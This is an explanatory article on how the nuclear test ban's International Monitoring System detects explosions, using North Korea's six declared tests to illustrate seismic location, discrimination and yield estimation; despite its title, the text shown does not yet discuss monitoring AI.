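# Global monitoring of nuclear tests, and whether AI activity could be monitored the same way

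## The nuclear test ban and the network built to check it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size, place or purpose. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), to check that states comply. When complete, the IMS will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about nine tenths of them already work. The stations record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive dust and gas. According to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared.

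The ban came late in the history of testing. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and the United States set off more than half of them, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, largely because the two superpowers could not agree on how to check for underground tests. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its soil, and the United States wanted seven. Testing therefore continued underground for another three decades.

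Negotiations on a full ban opened in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and it was adopted on 10 September.

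### What an explosion sends into rock, water and air

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, which physicists measure in tons or kilotons of TNT. One kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules. A bomb releases its energy in around a millionth of a second, and the effects that follow depend on what surrounds the bomb.

Underground, the heat vaporises the nearest rock and the pressure drives a shock wave outwards. Close in, the shock crushes the rock. Farther out it weakens until the rock springs back once it has passed, and from there it travels on as an ordinary seismic wave. Only a small part of the energy, in the region of one per cent or less, gets that far. It is still enough to cross the planet's interior, and a seismometer on another continent can record the wave within twenty minutes. Seismologists express its size as a body-wave magnitude, mb:

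mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

Here A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave (about a second) and Q is a correction for the distance and depth of the source. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole unit of magnitude means ground motion ten times as large. Estimating the yield from the magnitude requires further assumptions about the rock and the depth of the explosion.

Water carries sound much better than rock carries tremors. About a kilometre down, the ocean has a layer called the SOFAR channel, which bends sound back towards its middle. Sound can travel thousands of kilometres there with little loss, so eleven stations are enough for all the world's oceans. An explosion in the open air produces a blast wave that fades into infrasound, which is too low in pitch for people to hear. Air absorbs little of it, and warm layers and winds high in the atmosphere bend it back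 to the ground far away.

The fourth kind of evidence is radioactive material. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into lighter ones, many of them unstable. After a test in the atmosphere, these cling to dust and drift with the wind. After an underground test, molten rock traps most of them as it cools, but xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, can escape through cracks. The network monitors four radioactive forms of xenon (Xe-131m, Xe-133, Xe-133m and Xe-135), known together as radioxenon.

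Tremors and sound quickly reveal when and where an event happened, but a large conventional explosion produces almost the same signals. Radioactive products can show that an explosion was nuclear, but they travel only as fast as the wind and may reach detectors weeks later or never. Atmospheric transport modelling, which uses weather data to work out where the air has been, can trace them only roughly to their origin. A convincing case that a hidden test took place would ideally include both kinds of evidence.

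The network does not cover outer space. To detect tests there, states rely on their own satellites, sensors and spies, which diplomats call national technical means.

### Trials before there was a treaty

The seismic part of the system is twenty years older than the treaty. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts from both sides of the Cold War. The group was to work out how seismologists in different countries would exchange data if their governments ever agreed on a test ban. It had no mandate to negotiate the ban itself.

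The group worked out formats and procedures on paper before testing them. In 1984, stations in more than thirty countries sent one another measurements of the signals they had recorded, such as arrival times and amplitudes, over weather services' telegraph circuits. A second trial, in 1991, added the recorded waveforms, and four experimental centres each compiled the results. The experts then redesigned the system around a single centre. The third trial began in January 1995, during the treaty talks. A prototype data centre near Washington issued a daily bulletin of seismic events.

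The 1996 negotiators could therefore write into the treaty a seismic system, much of which had already been running for a year. They had no operating record for the other three technologies, which specialist groups designed during the talks.

### The stations

The treaty lists the site of every station. The planned numbers below come from the CTBTO's map, and the certified numbers from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified station has met the organisation's technical and operating requirements.

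| Type of facility | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Tremors, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Tremors, to refine the picture | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at half the sites gases | 80 | 73 |
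| Laboratories | Samples from radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The certified total had reached 307 by November 2025, according to a CTBTO press release carried by Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, bringing the total to at least 308. It was the last station the United States was due to provide, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). Noble-gas detection is further behind than the rest of the network. Of 40 planned systems, 32 were in place at the end of 2025 and 26 were certified.

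Many of the stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose signals a computer combines. The northern half of the hydroacoustic station off Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, is a simple one. As the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes, three underwater microphones, or hydrophones, hang 1,200 metres down in a triangle about two kilometres wide. A sound reaches one before the others, and the delay gives away its direction. For two sensors a distance d apart, a wave moving at speed c and meeting the line between them at an angle θ arrives with a delay of

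t = d cos θ / c

Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so the longest possible delay between hydrophones in this triangle is about 1.3 seconds. A sound from directly side-on to a pair of hydrophones reaches both at once, and its arrival time at the third shows which side it came from.

An array also reduces noise. The computer shifts each sensor's record by the expected delay and adds the records together. With N sensors, the signal grows N times, while random noise partly cancels itself and grows only by the square root of N. A signal therefore stands out four times as clearly with sixteen sensors as with one. The Antarctic station also reduces wind noise mechanically. Each of its four sensor sites has four hubs, with 24 noise-reduction lines running out from each hub like spokes. The lines average the air pressure over a patch of ground, which cancels small gusts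 but not infrasound waves, because those are far longer than the patch is wide.

Much of the work is keeping this equipment running. A seabed cable to the Diego Garcia triangle broke in 2014, and the hydrophones sent no data until a repair ship restored them in June 2026. All eleven hydroacoustic stations were then fully working for the first time, which no other network has yet achieved. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the rules require every station to be online at least 98 per cent of the time. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives lower averages for every network in 2024: 97.5 per cent for infrasound, 87.8 for primary seismic stations and 84.1 for auxiliary ones. The number of certified stations therefore somewhat overstates how much of the network is working at a given time.

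The auxiliary stations do worst, partly because the treaty makes each host country run and pay for its own. Poorer hosts have struggled, so the European Union and several governments now help with repairs. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* obliges all hosts and the organisation's secretariat to cooperate in building, financing and maintaining the stations, but the CTBTO has had to settle the terms with each country, down to customs duty on spare parts. Of the 89 hosts, 50 have signed such an agreement, and 42 of the agreements are in force.

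### One signal, from the sensor to the capitals

When an underground explosion shakes the ground at a primary seismic station, an instrument turns the motion into a voltage, and a digitiser measures that voltage dozens of times a second and timestamps each reading. A computer then signs the data by using a secret key to calculate a code from the readings. Anyone can later check the code against the readings, and the two won't match if someone has changed even one number on the way. This precaution matters because each station is in a state whose own tests it might record, and that state's technicians usually run it.

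The signed data then travel over a closed network of satellite, cable and mobile links to the CTBTO's International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which receives them almost at once. The links carry about 36 gigabytes of data and reports on an average day. The CTBTO expects its contractor to keep the links running 99.5 per cent of the time. In 2025 they ran 96.6 per cent of the time, a shortfall that the annual report attributes mostly to power cuts and maintenance at some of the stations.

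In Vienna, software scans each record for sudden rises in the signal above the background. It records the arrival time, the strength and, for an array, the direction. A truck or a rockfall can cause a single arrival, so the software looks for arrivals at several stations that one event would explain. It then guesses the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, predicts when the wave would reach each station, and adjusts the guess until the predictions match the recorded times as closely as possible.

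The results go into three automatic event lists. The first comes out about two hours after the event and the last about ten hours after that, as slower signals and data from auxiliary stations come in. These lists contain false events and miss real ones. The IDC has been working on a better method, called NET-VISA, which starts from hypothetical events instead of signals. The program calculates how likely a given set of events would be to produce the network's actual record, including the absence of signals at some stations, and searches for the set that makes that record most probable. In 2025 the member states' technical committee, Working Group B, agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list.

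Human analysts review the list event by event. They correct badly timed arrivals, discard events that the data do not support and add events the software missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The IDC plans to issue it within two days once the treaty is in force, but it now usually takes longer.

Radioactive evidence takes longer to collect and analyse. A particle station draws air through a filter for a day, lets short-lived natural radioactivity decay for up to another day, and then measures the filter for a third. The station sends the resulting spectrum to Vienna, and if it looks unusual, one of the laboratories can examine the sample again. Xenon detections are hard to interpret because medical-isotope plants and reactors release the same gas. Analysts need to know how this background varies, and the CTBTO has been running a European-funded project to measure it since 2008.

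Every state that has signed the treaty can access all the raw data and bulletins. A state normally receives them through a national data centre, which may be a large seismological institute or a couple of people with a computer. The CTBTO gives these centres free software and training, and since 2022 it has helped 17 states set up or revive one. National centres can add data that the IDC does not use, such as records from their own local stations.

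The IDC in Vienna locates and measures events and can filter out those that look clearly natural, but it leaves member states to decide whether a state has broken the treaty. The background document describes the centre's mission as support for "the verification responsibilities of States". This can look like weakness, and the organisation's statements after a suspicious event do sound very reserved. But a government that distrusts another's accusation can have its own scientists analyse the same recordings, which it could not do if the only evidence were an intelligence agency's summary.

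### The money and the law

The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $139.3 million. Its resources from 1997 to 2025 totalled about $3.1 billion, roughly 80 per cent of which went to verification, including $558 million to install and upgrade stations. Member states have frozen the budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce its real value while the oldest stations wear out. In August 2026 the European Union voiced concern about the freeze and urged states in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

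These sums pay for the verification of a treaty that is not in force. The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Thirty-five of them have ratified it. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States, whose Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999.

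Russia remains a signatory and stayed in the network. A few weeks after the withdrawal, it finished the last of its 32 stations, at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the Far East, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Completes Last IMS Station* (2024). Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) notes that Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

Nearly all states outside this group of nine support the treaty. The CTBTO counted 187 signatures in 2025 (Kimball gave 188 in October 2026), and on 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, 2026). But the treaty can't take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it, so ratifications by other states, such as Tonga, don't bring that closer.

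Until the treaty enters into force, the CTBTO formally remains a preparatory commission that runs the stations and data centre provisionally, and no state can demand an on-site inspection. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while considering ratification, and most lawyers would count a nuclear test as doing that. Otherwise, the large nuclear powers refrain from testing under voluntary moratoriums, which have looked less secure recently. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

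### What counts as an explosion

The treaty forbids "any nuclear explosion" but does not define the term or set a minimum size. A bomb that could destroy a city is banned under any definition, but weapons laboratories also do experiments with plutonium and high explosive that release very little nuclear energy or none, and whether those are legal depends on the definition.

According to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers all read the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but permitting subcritical experiments. This reading is known as zero yield. In a chain reaction, nuclei that split release neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reaction is supercritical, and grows, if each fission causes more than one further fission on average; below one, it is subcritical and dies out. Several of the five at first wanted to keep the right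 to conduct small tests, but gave up that demand in 1995 and 1996. The shared understanding appears in their statements and the negotiating record, but not in the treaty's text.

The zero-yield rule is legally clear but hard to verify with instruments. If k = 2, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and a chain reaction that starts from a single fission releases roughly a kiloton after 77 generations. If the reaction stops 30 generations sooner, the energy is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, and equals that of one gram of TNT. The two reactions differ in duration by well under a millionth of a second, and the rule forbids both. A seismometer thousands of kilometres away could record the first test if the rock transmits its shock well. It could not detect the second, in which the high explosive used to start the reaction would release far more energy than the plutonium.

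## North Korea's six declared tests in the seismic record, 2006 to 2017

North Korea carried out all six of its declared nuclear tests in tunnels at Punggye-ri, a mountainous site in the north-east of the country. It has never published their yields in a form that outsiders could check. Most of what other countries know about the explosions comes from seismometers hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, and much of the rest comes from announcements in North Korean state media. As 38 North's *Revisiting North Korea's Nuclear Tests* (2026) notes, these announcements are strategic messages rather than technical disclosures.

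The magnitudes and ranges of published yields in the table come from *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019). The station counts and location areas come from the CTBTO's pages on the tests. *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives the figures for the first three tests, and *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016), *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) give those for the fourth, fifth and sixth.

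| Date | IDC magnitude (mb) | IMS stations | Location area (km²) | Published yields (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 | 0.5–2 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 265 | 1–10.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 | 7.5–32.5 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | 77 | 214 | 2–24.4 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | over 100 | not given | 3–115 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | 109 | 30–300 |

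The station counts rose partly because the bombs got bigger and partly because the network grew from 89 seismic stations in 2006 to 130 in 2009 and 160 in 2013. The magnitudes and locations are fairly certain, but the yields are much less so. For the fifth test, the highest published estimate is almost forty times the lowest.

### Finding the time and place

When the IDC fits a location to the recorded arrivals, the time it predicts for station i is

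tᵢ = t₀ + T(Δᵢ, h)

where t₀ is the moment of the explosion, Δᵢ the distance to the station, h the depth, and T the travel time, which seismologists take from tables based on many earlier events. The unknowns are the latitude, longitude, depth and time, so four stations would be enough if the tables were perfect. Real rock is faster in some places than the tables assume and slower in others. Just below the Earth's crust a compressional wave travels at about eight kilometres a second, so a prediction that is half a second off can misplace the source by four kilometres.

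More stations make the location estimate more precise, especially if they lie in different directions from the explosion, because their errors partly cancel. In 2006 the first automatic list gave an area of 2,389 square kilometres in which the explosion had probably taken place. The CTBTO reported that the analysts' review, which used data from more stations, cut this to 880 square kilometres. Only the smaller area was within the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres for an on-site inspection.

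In 2006, member states had the automatic list of events less than two hours after the explosion and the reviewed bulletin two days later, though the IDC had to take staff off other work to meet that schedule. That day's bulletin listed more than a hundred events, including the explosion. In 2009, member states received the automatic estimate an hour and a half after the explosion, before North Korea had announced anything, according to the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009).

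Even an area of 109 square kilometres contains several mountains. Seismologists locate one test relative to another by comparing when waves from each arrive at the same station. Waves from two explosions a few hundred metres apart travel through almost the same rock, so any error in the predicted travel time affects both equally, and subtracting one arrival time from the other removes it. The remaining difference depends on when each test was fired and how far apart the two were. If one explosion is 100 metres closer to the station than the other, its waves take about a hundredth of a second less to get there.

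A computer slides one recording along the other until the two match best, because nobody can pick the start of a noisy wave that precisely by eye. This procedure, called cross-correlation, works well at Punggye-ri because successive tests produced such similar recordings. Won-Young Kim, a seismologist at Columbia University, called the 2009 seismogram "almost a carbon copy" of the 2006 one on the university's news site State of the Planet (2009). NORSAR's *Seismic Monitoring of the North Korea Nuclear Test Site* (2010) reports that at an array in Japan, the signals of the two tests on one sensor resembled each other more than the signals of a single test on neighbouring sensors did. The University of Vienna's *Nuclear test in North Korea* (2016) describes very similar records of the two 2016 tests from temporary stations in Austria and Slovakia.

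In *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, Kitov and colleagues (2021) used this method to locate the first five tests relative to one another to within about 100 metres, but could locate the sixth only to within about a kilometre. The calculation treats each explosion as a point, but the 2017 explosion was so large that the rock stopped behaving elastically out to about a kilometre from the bomb.

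Relative positions locate the tests with respect to one another but not on the map. To place them on the map, researchers have used satellite images of the tunnel entrances and radar measurements of how the ground moved after the January 2016 test. In the locations that Voytan and colleagues use, the 2006 test took place under a ridge in the east of the site. The other five took place under Mount Mantap, more than two kilometres to the west and all within a kilometre of one another. The absolute positions in recent studies differ by less than about half a kilometre.

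Each test's location under the mountain also gives its rough depth. Assuming the tunnels rise gently from their entrances so that water drains out, the map implies about 430 metres of rock above the 2006 and 2013 tests, 600 above the 2009 test and 710 above the last three.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

After seismologists locate an event, they need to work out what caused it, a step they call discrimination. Depth can rule out a nuclear explosion, because nobody can place a device 20 kilometres down, and many earthquakes start at that depth or deeper.

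Arrival times alone fix depth poorly, because a deeper source that went off slightly earlier produces nearly the same times at distant stations. An echo from the surface is more useful. Some of the energy travels upwards, reflects off the ground above the source and follows the direct wave to the station. For a source at depth h in rock with wave speed v, the echo of a nearly vertical wave arrives later by

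δt ≈ 2h / v

For a source 700 metres deep in granite, the echo arrives about a quarter of a second after the direct wave and overlaps it. For one 15 kilometres deep, the delay is about five seconds and the echo is easy to read. A late echo can therefore rule out an explosion, but an early one is only weak evidence of one, because earthquakes can be shallow too. In 2009 the IDC's analysts fixed the depth of the North Korean event at the surface.

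For shallow events, analysts need a different kind of evidence. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, as *Natural and Anthropogenic Sources of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasonic Waves* explains, so it mostly makes compressional waves, or P waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, making strong shear waves, or S waves, which move the ground from side to side. The P/S ratio, which is the size of the P waves divided by that of the S waves, should therefore be high for explosions and low for earthquakes.

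The CTBTO could compare North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, with an earthquake that had struck within 80 kilometres of the test site in 2002. The explosion measured magnitude 4.08 and the earthquake 3.93, and the seismic array at Wonju in South Korea recorded both. The explosion's record starts with a large, abrupt P wave and has little shear-wave energy after it, while most of the earthquake's energy arrives later.

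Walter, Dodge and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to all six tests and many earthquakes in the region in *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*. Using a station in north-east China, they compared the strength of P waves that had travelled along the top of the Earth's mantle with that of shear waves trapped in the crust. Since rock weakens the two kinds of wave at different rates, they first corrected each measurement for the distance travelled. At frequencies of two to four cycles a second, the ratio between the two clearly separated the six tests from the earthquakes. The ratio for these particular waves didn't depend on magnitude, so it distinguished the smallest test as well as the largest.

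Seismologists cannot yet fully explain why the P/S ratio works as well as it does. A perfectly symmetrical explosion in uniform rock would make no shear waves, but every real explosion makes some. Experiments with chemical explosives in Nevada suggest that the blast forces existing cracks in hard rock to slip, which produces shear waves at high frequencies. At lower frequencies, uneven rock near the source seems to turn other waves into shear waves. This difference may be why the ratio separates explosions from earthquakes much better above two cycles a second than below. Walter and colleagues also mention some very deeply buried Soviet tests that the ratio did not identify well. Several North Korean tests were also deep for their size, and nobody has fully explained why the ratio worked for them.

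Seismologists can also model the whole recording at longer periods to find the combination of motions at the source that would reproduce it. For the 2017 test, *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* attributes 53 per cent of the source to uniform expansion, 20 per cent to slip like that on a fault, and 27 per cent to stretching along one axis with compensating squeezing across it, or the reverse. For the September 2016 test, the shares were 62, 6 and 32 per cent. So even a source that is plainly an explosion includes a good deal of motion other than uniform expansion. Below a magnitude of about 3.5, the long waves are usually too weak to distinguish from background noise, and seismologists can use only the high-frequency ratio.

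### The magnitude test that nearly failed

Seismologists need another way to tell explosions from earthquakes when stations are too far away to record clear shear waves. The traditional method compares the body-wave magnitude, mb, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, and seismologists measure them at periods of around 20 seconds. An earthquake usually makes stronger surface waves than an explosion of the same mb because its source is larger and slower.

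The IDC applied this rule automatically to events of magnitude 3.5 and above. Its dividing line was

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

If an event lay above the line by more than its margin of error, the software set it aside as a probable earthquake. It kept all other events on the list for closer attention, without classifying any of them as explosions.

In *The Surface Wave Magnitude for the 9 October 2006 North Korean Nuclear Explosion*, Bonner, Herrmann and colleagues (2008) report a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 2.94 for the first North Korean test. Seismologists compare Ms with body-wave magnitude (mb) to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and at the test's mb of 4.1, the line separating the two is at an Ms of 2.93. The test was the only explosion they had analysed that this comparison did not easily identify as one.

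The second test came even closer to being discarded. The IDC gave it an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. The line at that mb lies at 3.43, so the event fell on the earthquake side, and only its margin of error kept it on the list. In *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* (2010), Karl Koch of Germany's geological survey found that one of the 15 station readings in the IDC's average was noise. He also found usable surface waves at seven more stations, mostly across northern Eurasia, and almost all of them gave values above the average. The corrected Ms was 3.74, farther on the earthquake side. Koch concluded that with the better data the software might well have set the test aside as an earthquake.

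Setting the test aside would have been an awkward mistake, but probably not a disastrous one. Events that the software sets aside stay in the main bulletin, and every member state can still access the recordings. The P/S ratio also pointed to an explosion, and North Korea had announced the test. But the software in Vienna would initially have mislabeled an unannounced test with the same magnitudes.

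The slope of the line caused part of the trouble. As yields grow among large explosions, energy shifts from the one-second waves used to measure mb towards longer periods. Ms therefore rises faster than mb, and a steep line fits the data. In small explosions the two magnitudes rise at about the same rate, so a steep line extended down to small events is too low, and small explosions plot above it.

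The other part is specific to the site. Patton and Taylor suggested in 2008 that the first test had damaged the rock above it less than most earlier tests had. Normally the shock reflects from the surface and pulls the overlying rock apart, and that motion cancels some of the explosion's surface waves. A small bomb under a lot of strong rock does less of this damage, so its surface waves stay large. The idea fits Punggye-ri but isn't a complete explanation. Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, noted that all three North Korean tests up to then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb, and that the physical basis of the rule was still not fully understood.

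Selby, Marshall and Bowers, of Britain's nuclear-test monitoring group, proposed a replacement in 2012:

Ms = mb − 0.64

Both early tests lie below this line, on the explosion side.

| Test | mb | Measured Ms | Old line | Revised line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.1 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| 2009 | 4.5 | 3.6 (Koch: 3.74) | 3.43 | 3.86 |

The 2009 test passes with either value of Ms, but by only 0.12 with Koch's. The revised rule's higher line also removes fewer small earthquakes, so analysts have more events to examine. For a network meant to find hidden explosions, that seems better than risking the removal of a real one.

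### From magnitude to yield

A seismometer measures ground motion, and getting from there to the energy of a bomb requires a formula based on earlier tests of known yield. A common one comes from Soviet explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for it gives

Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75)

For the 2006 test, (4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 is −0.47, which gives a yield of about 0.34 kilotons. For the 2017 test, (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 is 2.2, which gives a yield of about 158 kilotons. The 2017 test was two units of magnitude larger, which corresponds to a yield more than 460 times as large.

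The same exponent makes the estimated yield very sensitive to small errors in magnitude. A magnitude that is 0.1 too low lowers the estimate by about a quarter. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which uses different stations and somewhat different rules to measure magnitude, put each of the six tests 0.2 higher than the IDC did. For the 2017 test, the USGS magnitude of 6.3 gives a yield of 293 kilotons instead of 158.

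Changing the formula affects the yield estimate just as much. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* uses a relation from Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, with the same slope but a constant of 4.25. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*, an early analysis of the 2006 explosion, uses 4.262 + 0.973 log₁₀ Y for hard rock and yields below 120 kilotons. Voytan and colleagues derived a relation for Punggye-ri, 4.13 + 0.9 log₁₀ Y, for use with USGS magnitudes.

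| Relation | 2006, IDC mb 4.1 | 2006, USGS mb 4.3 | 2017, IDC mb 6.1 | 2017, USGS mb 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 0.34 kt | 0.63 kt | 158 kt | 293 kt |
| Novaya Zemlya | 0.63 kt | 1.2 kt | 293 kt | 541 kt |
| General hard rock | 0.68 kt | 1.1 kt | 77 kt | 124 kt |
| Punggye-ri | – | 1.5 kt | – | 258 kt |

The results for 2017 run from 77 to 541 kilotons. They do not all deserve equal weight, because a yield formula is valid only for magnitudes measured the same way as those used to derive it. Kim (2019) took recordings from about 40 stations that had registered most of the tests, converted them into what Cold War analogue instruments would have recorded, and remeasured the magnitudes so that the old formulas could apply. This makes the magnitudes comparable but does not settle which test site Punggye-ri resembles.

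Rock affects an explosion's seismic magnitude both at the source and along the waves' path. Dry, porous rock absorbs much of the shock as its pores collapse, while granite transmits more of it. Hot mantle weakens short waves more than cold mantle does, so the same bomb in the same kind of rock can produce different magnitudes in two countries. Geologists infer from maps and drainage patterns that Mount Mantap consists of granite or a similar rock, diorite, under layers of volcanic rock. The rock around the 2006 test was probably more fractured. No outsider knows the rock's properties at the depth of the bombs.

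A deeply buried bomb makes a smaller cavity and weaker seismic waves than an equal bomb nearer the surface, because the weight of the rock above resists the explosion. Magnitude alone therefore can't distinguish a large deep test from a smaller shallow one. American testers in Nevada typically buried a device at about 120 metres times the cube root of its yield in kilotons. For 1.4 kilotons, the preferred estimate of Voytan and colleagues for the 2006 test, this rule gives around 135 metres, but the bomb was probably some 430 metres down. For 250 kilotons it gives about 755 metres, close to the estimated depth of the 2017 test. The small tests were thus much deeper than the usual formulas assume, while the largest was near the assumed depth. This helps to explain why magnitude rises by 0.9 for each tenfold increase in yield at Punggye-ri, compared with 0.75 at Semipalatinsk and 0.81 in Nevada.

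Voytan and colleagues avoided borrowed formulas as far as they could. They first measured only the opening quarter of a second of each P wave, at frequencies above four cycles a second, where the echo from the surface interferes least. The result depended heavily on which stations they compared. They had 18 usable readings for the 2006 test, all from a sensitive array in Australia, and 517 for the 2017 test from around the world. The 2017 waves were 9.3 times as large as those of 2006 when they compared plain averages, but 34.8 times as large when they compared only stations that had recorded both tests.

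They then used more of each recording. The signal of an explosion at a given station is the source, S, modified by everything on the path and in the instrument, which can be written together as R. For two tests close together, R is the same:

O₁ = S₁ * R and O₂ = S₂ * R

The asterisk stands for convolution, the operation that combines a source with the effects of its path. It follows that

S₂ * O₁ = S₁ * O₂

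Because R has dropped out, the researchers didn't need to know how the Earth changed the waves. They tried many yields and depths for the two model sources until the two sides matched at as many stations as possible. This gives good ratios between yields, but it can't give the yields themselves unless one is already known, and none is known at Punggye-ri. The researchers therefore used their first method's estimate of 18.8 kilotons for the September 2016 test and scaled the others to it, which gave 1.4, 5.0, 13.2 and 11.2 kilotons for the first four tests and 250 kilotons for the last.

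The web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests* lists 2018 estimates by Yao and colleagues, who put the 2017 test much lower, at 109 kilotons, give or take 49. Their estimates for 2013, January 2016 and September 2016 are 13.5, 11.4 and 18.0 kilotons, all within one kiloton of the figures above. The two sets differ more in proportion for the smallest test, at 0.48 against 1.4 kilotons, and the largest, at 109 against 250. One would expect this pattern if the sets differed mainly in how yield scales with signal, because two curves of different steepness can cross in the middle of the data and still be far apart at the ends.

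The higher figure depends on several assumptions about the 2017 test. In *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, Chaves, Lay and Voytan (2018) estimated 230 kilotons, give or take 50, for a bomb 750 metres down. They assumed that shattered rock around the cavity had delayed the surface echo to more than twice its normal lag. They also used an average value for how much the Earth weakens P waves, which Voytan and colleagues reused for the other tests. Varying the tunnel's slope and the echo's delay gives 2017 estimates from 200 to 290 kilotons. All these figures depend on one mathematical model of how an explosion drives the surrounding rock. Rival models exist, and the quoted margins do not include the chance that this one is wrong.

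So without calibration, even careful studies can be expected to agree only to within about a factor of two. To do better, seismologists would need one Punggye-ri test with an independently measured yield. An AGU press release, *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, compared 250 kilotons with 16 Hiroshima bombs and said the figure was at the high end of earlier ranges. A yield of 109 or 250 kilotons doesn't establish whether the device was a true hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed, because the United States got 500 kilotons from a pure fission bomb in 1952.

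### The collapse and the later tremors

Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, the network recorded a second event at about the same place, two units of magnitude smaller. The CTBTO's analysts soon ruled out a second explosion, which had been reasonable to suspect because the event was as large as the 2006 test. By April 2018 they considered the signal consistent with a collapsing cavity.

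The cavity left by an underground nuclear explosion can collapse minutes, hours or days later. Walter and colleagues compared the North Korean event with Atrisco, a 138-kiloton American test in Nevada in 1982. About 20 minutes after Atrisco, the cavity's roof collapsed, producing a magnitude 4.0 event and leaving a crater 359 metres wide and 34 metres deep. In the Nevada recordings, the collapse's long surface waves are almost an upside-down copy of the explosion's, because the ground moved inwards instead of outwards.

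Analysts using the P/S ratio alone would have classed the 2017 collapse as an earthquake. Walter and colleagues therefore added a second ratio, the strength of low-frequency shear waves divided by that of high-frequency ones. This ratio was far higher for the collapse than for the earthquakes or the bombs, because falling rock is a slower process than a shock wave or a fault slipping and makes comparatively little high-frequency motion. With both ratios, one station in China was enough to separate all three kinds of event.

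The tremors continued, and the CTBTO had counted more than 30 near the site by late April 2018. Researchers at Columbia's Lamont-Doherty observatory traced a series of shocks over eight months to a previously unmapped fault, according to *North Korea's 2017 bomb test set off later earthquakes, new analysis finds* (2018). Walter and colleagues objected to calling such events aftershocks. When they searched older recordings for signals of the same shape, they found related events from 2014 and perhaps 2011, years before the sixth test. The shocks lay four to eight kilometres north of the site and did not die away as regularly as aftershocks do. The tests may have provoked them, or the area may simply have small earthquakes of its own. Both views hold that the shocks were natural ruptures in the rock and not further bombs, which is the distinction that matters for monitoring.

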